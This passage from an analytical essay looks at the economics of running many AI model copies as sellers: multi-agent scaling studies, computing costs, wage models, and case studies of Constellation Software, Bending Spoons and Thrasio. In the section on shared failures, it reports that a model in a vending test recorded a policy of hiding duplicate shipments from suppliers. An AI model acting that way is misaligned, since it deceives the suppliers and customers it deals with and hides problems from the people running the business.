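n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5.

Larger groups can even do worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured the accuracy of groups of agents running on the same model. Groups of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only lost accuracy as agents were added. With models about ten times that size, groups could beat a single agent, but accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the group grew past its best size. Accuracy on knowledge questions held up better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordination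 helps less when a single agent already performs well, and that groups have extra overhead on tasks that need many software tools. Errors also spread more easily when no central agent checks the work.

Better organization can raise these limits. In *MonoScale* (2026), a model assigns tasks to a growing pool of agents and keeps notes on what each can and can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the system scored 11.7 percent with three agents and no notes. With notes, it scored 15.6 percent with five agents, 18.7 percent with seven and 19.9 percent with ten. The notes may explain part of the first increase, and the last three agents added only 1.2 percentage points. In a separate test that included malfunctioning agents, performance without notes collapsed as the pool grew, even when a stronger model assigned the tasks.

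The best result for large groups comes from *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (October 2026). It describes a system in which agents publish messages for the others to build on, without anyone assigning them jobs. The system kept improving up to 128 agents, all running on one small model, while competing systems had diminishing or negative returns. The paper attributes the difference to its design, which limits how much agents have to read. An agent that failed did little damage, because the others carried on without its messages. The limits in the earlier studies may therefore come partly from poor organization, which an operator could fix.

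None of these experiments measured income, and higher accuracy can still reduce profit. Suppose a single copy succeeds at 40 percent of $200 jobs and costs $5 in computing per attempt. It nets an average of $75 per job before platform fees. If ten copies on the same job succeed 60 percent of the time and cost $50 in total, they net an average of $70. The nine extra copies raise expected income by $40, so they are worth running only if each costs less than about $4.44. Ten copies on ten separate jobs would net an average of $750, provided that ten jobs are available.

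### Computing costs and shared failures

An extra copy can add much less to the operator's total income than it appears to earn. In the niche where the price is 100 − 0.01Q dollars, suppose each copy does 100 jobs a year at a computing cost of $10 a job. With 60 copies, each earns $4,000 and costs $1,000, so all of them look profitable. But the sixtieth copy lowers the price of every job, which reduces the operator's gross income by $1,900, and it also costs $1,000 to run. The operator would make the most profit with 45 copies. If computing fell to $1 a job, the best number would rise only to 49 or 50.

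On Upwork, a copy that completes one $200 project a day keeps about $160 after the platform's fees. If computing costs $50 a project, a thousand copies would net about $40 million a year, but at $150 they would net less than $4 million. Both figures assume every attempt succeeds. To break even, a copy must succeed about 31 percent of the time at $50 an attempt and about 94 percent at $150.

More expensive models don't always earn back their extra cost. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra finished with $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, but Andon Labs paid $810 to run Astra for the simulated year, compared with $104 for Sol. The difference in running costs reduced Astra's lead to $381. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $476 to run and earned less than Sol.

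A thousand copies working through one account are also riskier than a thousand human freelancers with the same average income. Suppose each account has an independent 10 percent chance of being banned during the year. About 100 of the freelancers will lose their accounts, while the copies have a 10 percent chance of losing all their income at once. XBOW had a small version of this problem when a programme that doesn't allow automatic scanners removed it.

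Errors can also hit all the copies at once, because they share weights and often instructions. If an update made every delivery faulty and went unnoticed for a week, 1,000 copies each doing one $200 project a day would owe customers $1.4 million in refunds. Bad habits could spread the same way. In Andon Labs' test, Grok 4.7 recorded a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. If many copies worked from the same notes, one such policy could expose the whole business to complaints.

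### Wages when AI workers multiply

An operator whose copies have filled one niche can send them into others. But if AI could do every kind of work, the number of workers could grow faster than the economy could use them. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, that this could push human wages below what people need to survive. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any invented later.

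His argument starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here L is the number of workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Since a is below 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows enough to offset this. If AI can do everything humans can, running more of it has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and technology is unchanged.

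| Workers, human and AI | Other capital | Wage per worker | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | unchanged | −60% | 4.0 times as much |
| 10 times as many | doubled | −47% | 5.3 times as much |
| 10 times as many | 10 times as much | unchanged | 10 times as much |
| 100 times as many | unchanged | −84% | 15.8 times as much |

Total wages keep rising in this model, whereas income in a niche with a straight demand line peaks and then falls. An operator that owned all the AI workers could therefore keep earning more by adding copies, though each new copy would add less than the last. The formula covers only production and assumes buyers want whatever the economy can make.

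The wage falls only if AI workers multiply faster than everything else they need. Barnett finds this plausible because the world's supply of computing doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. But he says it might not happen soon, because AI could help build factories and infrastructure faster and could speed up research, which would raise A. In the first row of the table, technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to keep the wage where it was. Barnett thinks wages could well keep rising for many years after companies deploy AGI widely.

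Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because some resources, such as land, can't grow through investment. If land is a necessary input, a and b add up to less than 1, and wages fall even when capital keeps pace with the number of workers. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, ten times as many workers and ten times as much capital would cut wages by about 21 percent. Technology could offset this only while it keeps improving, and he argues that physical limits must eventually stop that improvement. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

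Comparative advantage could keep people employed in tasks where they give up less than AI would. Barnett accepts this point, which is a common objection, but it doesn't guarantee that those jobs would pay enough to live on. AI workers need energy instead of food, and if they need less of it per unit of work than people do, competition can push pay below what a person needs to survive. Operators would then also earn little from each copy, because its work would sell for close to what it costs to run.

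Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own guesses, based on how fast he expects AI, capital and technology to grow, and don't come from the formula. They cover only wages, and people could also live on dividends, government payments or charity.

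## How many niches it takes to earn billions

Once idle copies move into new niches, an operator's total income depends on how many niches it enters and how much each one yields. The number it needs is

niches needed = target ÷ (spending in the niche × share won × net margin)

The share won is the fraction of buyers' yearly spending that goes to the seller, and the net margin is the seller's net income divided by its gross income. A seller could net $1 billion a year from 1,000 niches that yield $1 million each, 100 that yield $10 million, 10 that yield $100 million, or one very large market, such as the sale of AI models.

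Suppose a niche has $60 million of spending a year, about the average for one of Upwork's 64 domains, and an AI seller wins 10 percent of it by doing 10,000 jobs at $600 each. The costs below are the ones used earlier for Upwork: 20 percent of the price in platform fees, $150 of computing per job, and $40 in bids for each job won.

| Item | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Spending in the niche | $60 million |
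| Seller's gross income | $6.0 million |
| Platform fees | −$1.2 million |
| Computing | −$1.5 million |
| Bids | −$0.4 million |
| Net income | $2.9 million |

At a net margin of 48 percent, earning $1 billion would take about 345 such niches. All 64 domains on Upwork would yield only $186 million, so the seller would have to find most of its niches elsewhere. Small errors in spending, share and margin also compound, because the three are multiplied together. If all three turn out to be half as large as expected, the seller needs eight times as many niches, or about 2,760.

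### When each niche is smaller than the last

Niches differ in size, and a sensible seller enters the best ones first. Suppose the best yields $100 million a year and the k-th best yields

$100 million ÷ k^a

The exponent a sets how fast the yields fall. If a is 0, all niches yield the same amount. If a is 1, the second-best niche yields half as much as the best, and the tenth-best yields a tenth as much.

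| a | Yield of the 10th niche | Niches needed for $1 billion | Yield of the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $32 million | 33 | $17 million |
| 0.75 | $18 million | 128 | $2.6 million |
| 1 | $10 million | about 12,400 | about $8,000 |
| 1.5 | $3.2 million | no number is enough | none |

A seller that knows only how much its best niche yields knows very little about how many niches it needs to earn $1 billion. The best niche yields the same amount in every row, yet ten niches are enough in one row and no number is enough in another. With a at 1, the first 1,000 niches yield $749 million, and earning the remaining $251 million takes another 11,400. With a at 1.5, yields shrink so fast that even infinitely many niches would add up to only $261 million.

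Nobody seems to have measured the exponent a for niches, but Amazon's marketplace gives a rough idea. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s seller count falls as revenue concentrates among top sellers* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Marketplace Pulse that Amazon.com has 500,000 active sellers and that fewer than 8,000 of them make about half of US sales by outside merchants. An exponent of about 0.87 would produce that split. If yields fell at the same rate from one niche to the next, starting at $100 million for the best, earning $1 billion would take about 470 niches, and the last would yield about $470,000.

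That estimate is weak because a seller on Amazon may serve several niches or share one with hundreds of rivals, and because two numbers are too few to show that sizes follow the formula at all. Amazon also disputes the figures. If they are right, sales are becoming more concentrated, since about 15,000 sellers accounted for the same half of sales a few years ago. With a higher exponent, it takes more niches to earn the same income.

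### Where expansion stops paying

So far, entering a niche has cost nothing. In practice the seller has to study the buyers, make or adapt a product, open accounts and get noticed. Let F be the cost of entering and staying in one niche, per year. A one-time cost counts over the life of the niche, so $50,000 spent on a niche that lasts five years is $10,000 a year, ignoring interest. The seller should stop at the niche whose yield just covers F, which is number

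k = ($100 million ÷ F)^(1/a)

The table uses a = 1.

| Cost per niche a year | Niches worth entering | Income before entry costs | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | $519 million | $419 million |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $749 million | $649 million |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | $979 million | $879 million |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | $1,209 million | $1,109 million |

If entering each niche cost $10,000, a seller that expanded from 10,000 niches to 12,400 would gain $21 million but spend $24 million. To net $1 billion after entry costs, it would need more than 33,000 niches, each with an entry cost of less than about $3,000 a year. Entry costs matter much less when yields fall slowly. With a = 0.5, an entry cost of $1 million per niche raises the number of niches needed only from 33 to 35.

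F should also include the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs $10,000 a year and one in ten succeeds, each successful niche costs $100,000, which lowers the best possible net income in the table from $879 million to $649 million. For apps, where most newcomers find almost no users, failed attempts could easily be the largest part of the cost.

### Constellation Software

A few companies already earn their money from many small markets. The clearest case is Constellation Software, a Canadian company that buys and runs makers of software for particular trades, such as public transport, utilities and pharmacies. It has more than 1,100 businesses, organized in nine groups. Dividing its results for 2025, its last full financial year (Constellation Software, 2026), by 1,100 gives the averages per business, which are slightly too high if the true number of businesses is larger.

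| 2025 | Whole company | Average per business |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (gross) | $11,623 million | $10.6 million |
| Free cash flow | $1,683 million | $1.5 million |
| Net income | $512 million | $0.47 million |

It would take about 650 average businesses to bring in $1 billion a year in free cash flow, which here means the cash left for shareholders after running costs, interest and equipment, but before the company buys more businesses. It would take about 2,150 to bring in the same amount in net income.

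Much of the gap is the cost of entry. When Constellation buys a business, it records the software and customer relationships as assets and deducts their price from profit over several years. Constellation Software's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2026) puts the deduction for intangible assets at $1,182 million in 2025, or about $1.1 million per business. The deduction uses no cash that year, because Constellation has already paid for the businesses, but it is a fair stand-in for F. An AI that built its own products would pay for development and failures instead of acquisitions.

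Morningstar's *Constellation Software Inc* estimates that no single business contributes materially to the group's earnings, which is some evidence about the exponent a. If 1,100 businesses shared Constellation's revenue with a = 1, the largest would have 13 percent of it, or $1.5 billion, which would be material. With a = 0.5, the largest would have 1.5 percent, or about $180 million. Constellation's collection therefore looks more like the case where a few dozen good niches are enough. But the company chose these businesses, and for most of its history it has looked for small ones, so their even sizes may reflect its preferences more than how niche sizes are distributed in the market.

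Morningstar also counted only about 150 kinds of trade among more than 1,000 businesses in 2023, or roughly seven businesses per trade. Many of these businesses probably sell in different countries, which puts them in separate niches, but some must have the same customers.

Constellation runs its businesses with little central management. The Pursuit of Compounding's *Constellation Software 2026 AGM Update*, a newsletter written by shareholders, quotes Constellation's president, Mark Miller, as saying that the leaders of the individual businesses decide which AI tools to use. This approach requires many employees. Morningstar lists 69,000, or about 63 per business, and staff cost $5.9 billion in 2025, 51 percent of revenue. Administrative staff alone cost about $1.1 million per business.

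Revenue rose by 15 percent in 2025, but by only 3 percent excluding acquisitions and currency changes. Growth would be this slow if most of the businesses were near the ceilings of their niches, but it could also be slow because managers prefer buying businesses to expanding the ones they own.

Constellation has to keep buying companies to keep growing, and it spent $1.6 billion on acquisitions that year. According to The Pursuit of Compounding, even 200 small purchases a year no longer make much difference to a company of this size. Constellation has also begun to buy minority stakes in large listed companies, including Asseco and Sabre. Competition for private businesses is "very strong", Miller said on a call in March 2026, according to MarketBeat.

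### Bending Spoons

Bending Spoons, an Italian company, buys fewer and larger businesses than Constellation. Tech.eu's *Bending Spoons files for US IPO* (2026) reports more than 50 acquisitions, including AOL and the note-taking app Evernote, and revenue that rose from $387 million in 2023 to $1.31 billion in 2025. The company expects about $3.08 billion in 2026, according to Teleborsa's *Bending Spoons batte le stime e alza la guidance* (2026). The 2026 forecast works out to around $60 million in revenue per acquisition, nearly six times Constellation's average.

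Businesses in large niches are expensive to buy. Bending Spoons paid $1.29 billion for Airtable and $1.36 billion for Miro, two tools for office teams, and has agreed to pay $3.68 billion for the email marketing service Mailchimp. These prices include the businesses' debt. At the end of September 2026, Bending Spoons had net debt of $4.0 billion.

Interest expense was $107 million in the third quarter, more than 60 percent of operating profit. Revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, but profit before tax fell from $85 million to $47 million because the quarter included a $65 million charge that belonged to earlier periods. Without that charge, profit before tax would have risen by about a third, still far less than revenue rose.

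Bending Spoons manages its businesses in the opposite way to Constellation. It rebuilds each product itself, offers severance to many of the previous staff and uses its own tools across the portfolio. One of these tools sends most programming tasks to cheap open AI models and the hardest to expensive private ones. Bending Spoons says each of its engineers now completes more than four times as many pull requests as at the start of 2026. Yet revenue from the businesses it already owned grew by only 3 percent in the third quarter. Price changes and cancelled subscriptions also affect that figure, but it is consistent with the evidence from GitHub that AI increases the amount of code much more than the results of that code.

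Owning different products has helped Bending Spoons offset some declines. Bending Spoons (2026) reports that in the second quarter, growth at the pet-tracking service Tractive and the file-sharing service WeTransfer outweighed falling revenue from two older apps, Remini and Splice. These products have different buyers and don't all depend on the same store. Subscriptions made up 93 percent of sales in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so most customers pay again without the company having to find them a second time.

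### Thrasio

Thrasio, a US company founded in 2018, bought brands from small merchants on Amazon. Digital Commerce 360 (2024), citing the company's website, reports that Thrasio had paid more than half a billion dollars to the sellers of over 200 brands. That is about $2.5 million per brand. At its peak in 2021, investors valued Thrasio at up to $10 billion. It filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2024.

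Best at Amazon's *A Deep Dive Into Thrasio's Bankruptcy Filing*, by a former Amazon manager, reports from court papers that Thrasio expected $97 million in revenue and $131 million in costs over the next 13 weeks. The costs included interest and the bankruptcy itself. At that rate, its annual revenue would have been about $388 million, though holiday sales would probably have raised the total.

| Company | Businesses or brands | Gross revenue a year | Average gross revenue | Net income a year |
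|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation Software, 2025 | over 1,100 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 million | $512 million |
| Bending Spoons, 2026 | over 50 bought | $3.08 billion | about $60 million | about $360 million |
| Thrasio, early 2024 | over 200 bought | $388 million | $1.9 million | about −$140 million |

The net figure for Bending Spoons is four times its third-quarter result, which included a one-time tax benefit of $57 million. The net figure for Thrasio is four times its forecast loss.

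Thrasio had borrowed $855 million. At 10 percent, interest would be about $86 million a year, so brands grossing $388 million would need a 22 percent margin just to cover it. Thrasio's other costs were larger than the interest. The company had raised more than $3 billion, about six times the total it gave on its website for brand purchases, and it lost $680 million in 2021 and $419 million in 2022.

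Much of that went into goods and buildings. According to ElevenFlo's AI-assisted summary of the court filings, Thrasio bought stock and leased warehouses for the pandemic surge in online shopping. By the end of 2022 demand had returned to normal, and Thrasio had about $425 million of excess stock. It used more than 40 logistics companies, where two or three is usual. By the time of the filing it was selling 24,000 products and had 376 bank accounts. Each new brand seems to have made the company harder to run, whereas Constellation leaves each business to its own managers.

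Thrasio's brands also depended on Amazon. About 95 percent of the marketing budget went on advertising there or bringing shoppers to the site. Owning two hundred brands of pillows, pans and pet products doesn't protect a seller from a change in Amazon's fees, which affects them all on the same day. A new fee of 1 percent of sales would cost a seller with a 10 percent margin a tenth of its net income. Thrasio's own account of its failure lists reliance on Amazon as one of several causes, after the stock and the warehouses.

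Thrasio's bankruptcy is poor evidence about the chances of an AI that sold only digital products, because the AI would have no unsold stock. It would still be exposed to a slowdown that hit all its niches at once. According to *Buy It Again* (Sapp, 2026), Thrasio was one of more than 100 firms that bought Amazon brands, mostly with borrowed money, and at least two others, SellerX and Benitago, also ended up in bankruptcy or restructuring when online shopping slowed. Owning more brands didn't protect them, because demand for all the brands fell together.

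Thrasio left bankruptcy in June 2024 with about $495 million less debt and a plan to focus on its best brands, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Aggregator and Former 'Unicorn' Thrasio Exits Bankruptcy, Names New CEO* (2024). In the earlier table's terms, it had expanded past the niche where adding more stops being profitable and had to cut back.

### What AI changes

An AI seller could run small businesses with far fewer people. If Constellation could halve its staff costs and the AI cost nothing, each business would earn another $2.7 million a year before tax. Average free cash flow would rise from $1.5 million to about $4.2 million, and earning $1 billion a year would take about 240 businesses instead of 650. This is the most favourable case, because computing isn't free and customers would want lower prices once rivals had made the same savings.

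AI also lowers the cost of learning a trade. A general model's training already covers some dental billing, bus timetables and wedding photography, so an operator doesn't have to hire a specialist to find out whether a niche is worth entering. Development is getting faster too. The head of Lumine, one of Constellation's groups, told shareholders in May 2026 that the time from an idea to working software had fallen from months to hours. He was speaking to investors worried about AI, but some speedup is plausible, though it won't necessarily make sales faster.

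Lower entry costs open up niches too small for any human team. A business that grosses $200,000 a year can't support many employees, but it could support a copy of an AI. In the example where a is 1, cutting the cost per niche from $100,000 to $10,000 makes 9,000 more niches worth entering. Net income rises by only $230 million, or about $26,000 per added niche, because the new niches are small. If rivals' costs also fall, competition will reduce that gain.

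### What stays scarce

Some obstacles remain even as AI gets cheaper. Upwork allows only one account per person, however many trades the AI knows. Law, medicine and finance often require a licence, which a model can't get just by passing the exam. A small software company's customers may have relied on it for years to run their payroll or their ambulances, so a newcomer with a better program still has to persuade them to risk switching. Miller, Constellation's president, said in May that the company hadn't seen any customers leave specifically because of AI, but he has an interest in saying so, and customers may not have had time to leave.

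A buyer of businesses pays partly for trust that someone else has built up. Sapp describes a pillow on Amazon with more than 264,000 ratings. In 2024, a customer who reordered it complained that the new pillow was different, but in October 2026 the same listing was still the bestseller in its category. A newcomer with an identical pillow would start with no ratings.

Niches can also overlap. A person who buys a seller's to-do app has less reason to buy the same seller's calendar app, and a small firm pays for all its software from one budget. Suppose every niche yields $1 million, but a fifth of the revenue from each new one replaces sales the seller would have made in its other niches. Each new niche then adds only $800,000, and earning $1 billion takes 1,250 niches instead of 1,000. Adding up the niches' separate ceilings ignores this cannibalization and so overstates what the seller could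 earn in total.

However, selling to the same buyers in several niches also lowers F. Harris, another of Constellation's groups, owns businesses that make software for hospitals, doctors' practices and pharmacies, and they sell to one another's customers. A Harris company spends less to win a hospital that already trusts another Harris company. The overlap also lowers the total that the niches can yield, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether the products compete for the same money.

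### Starting without capital

All three companies bought businesses that already had customers, and they had the capital to do it. Constellation pays for most of its purchases with the cash its businesses produce. Bending Spoons borrowed money, and it raised $1.1 billion by going public in 2026. An AI starting from nothing would have none of these sources of capital, so it would have to build its first businesses itself.

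Bending Spoons chose to avoid starting businesses from scratch. After its founders had tried building products, the company concluded that "luck mattered a great deal at the early stages of a business", the Miami Herald reports, and that running an established business well depended more on things a team could control. An AI seller running thousands of copies of itself could try many ideas at once and so depend less on luck, but it would have to pay for the computing used in its first failures before it had any income.

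How fast a seller can grow from one niche to many depends on how soon each niche earns back what it cost to enter. Suppose every niche yields $1 million a year and the seller reinvests everything. If a niche earns back its cost in a year, the number of niches doubles every year, and one becomes 1,000 in ten years. If it takes three months, the same growth takes two and a half years. Constellation's purchases take much longer to earn back their cost. If its $1.6 billion bought about 200 companies in 2025, they cost around $8 million each, and a company with the group's average free cash flow would need about five years to earn that back. Reinvestment would then add about 20 percent a year, and growing from one niche to 1,000 would take 38 years.

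An AI that builds cheap digital products could have much shorter payback times than that. But it would enter the best niches first, so later ones would take longer to earn back the same entry cost, and growth would slow well before the thousandth niche.
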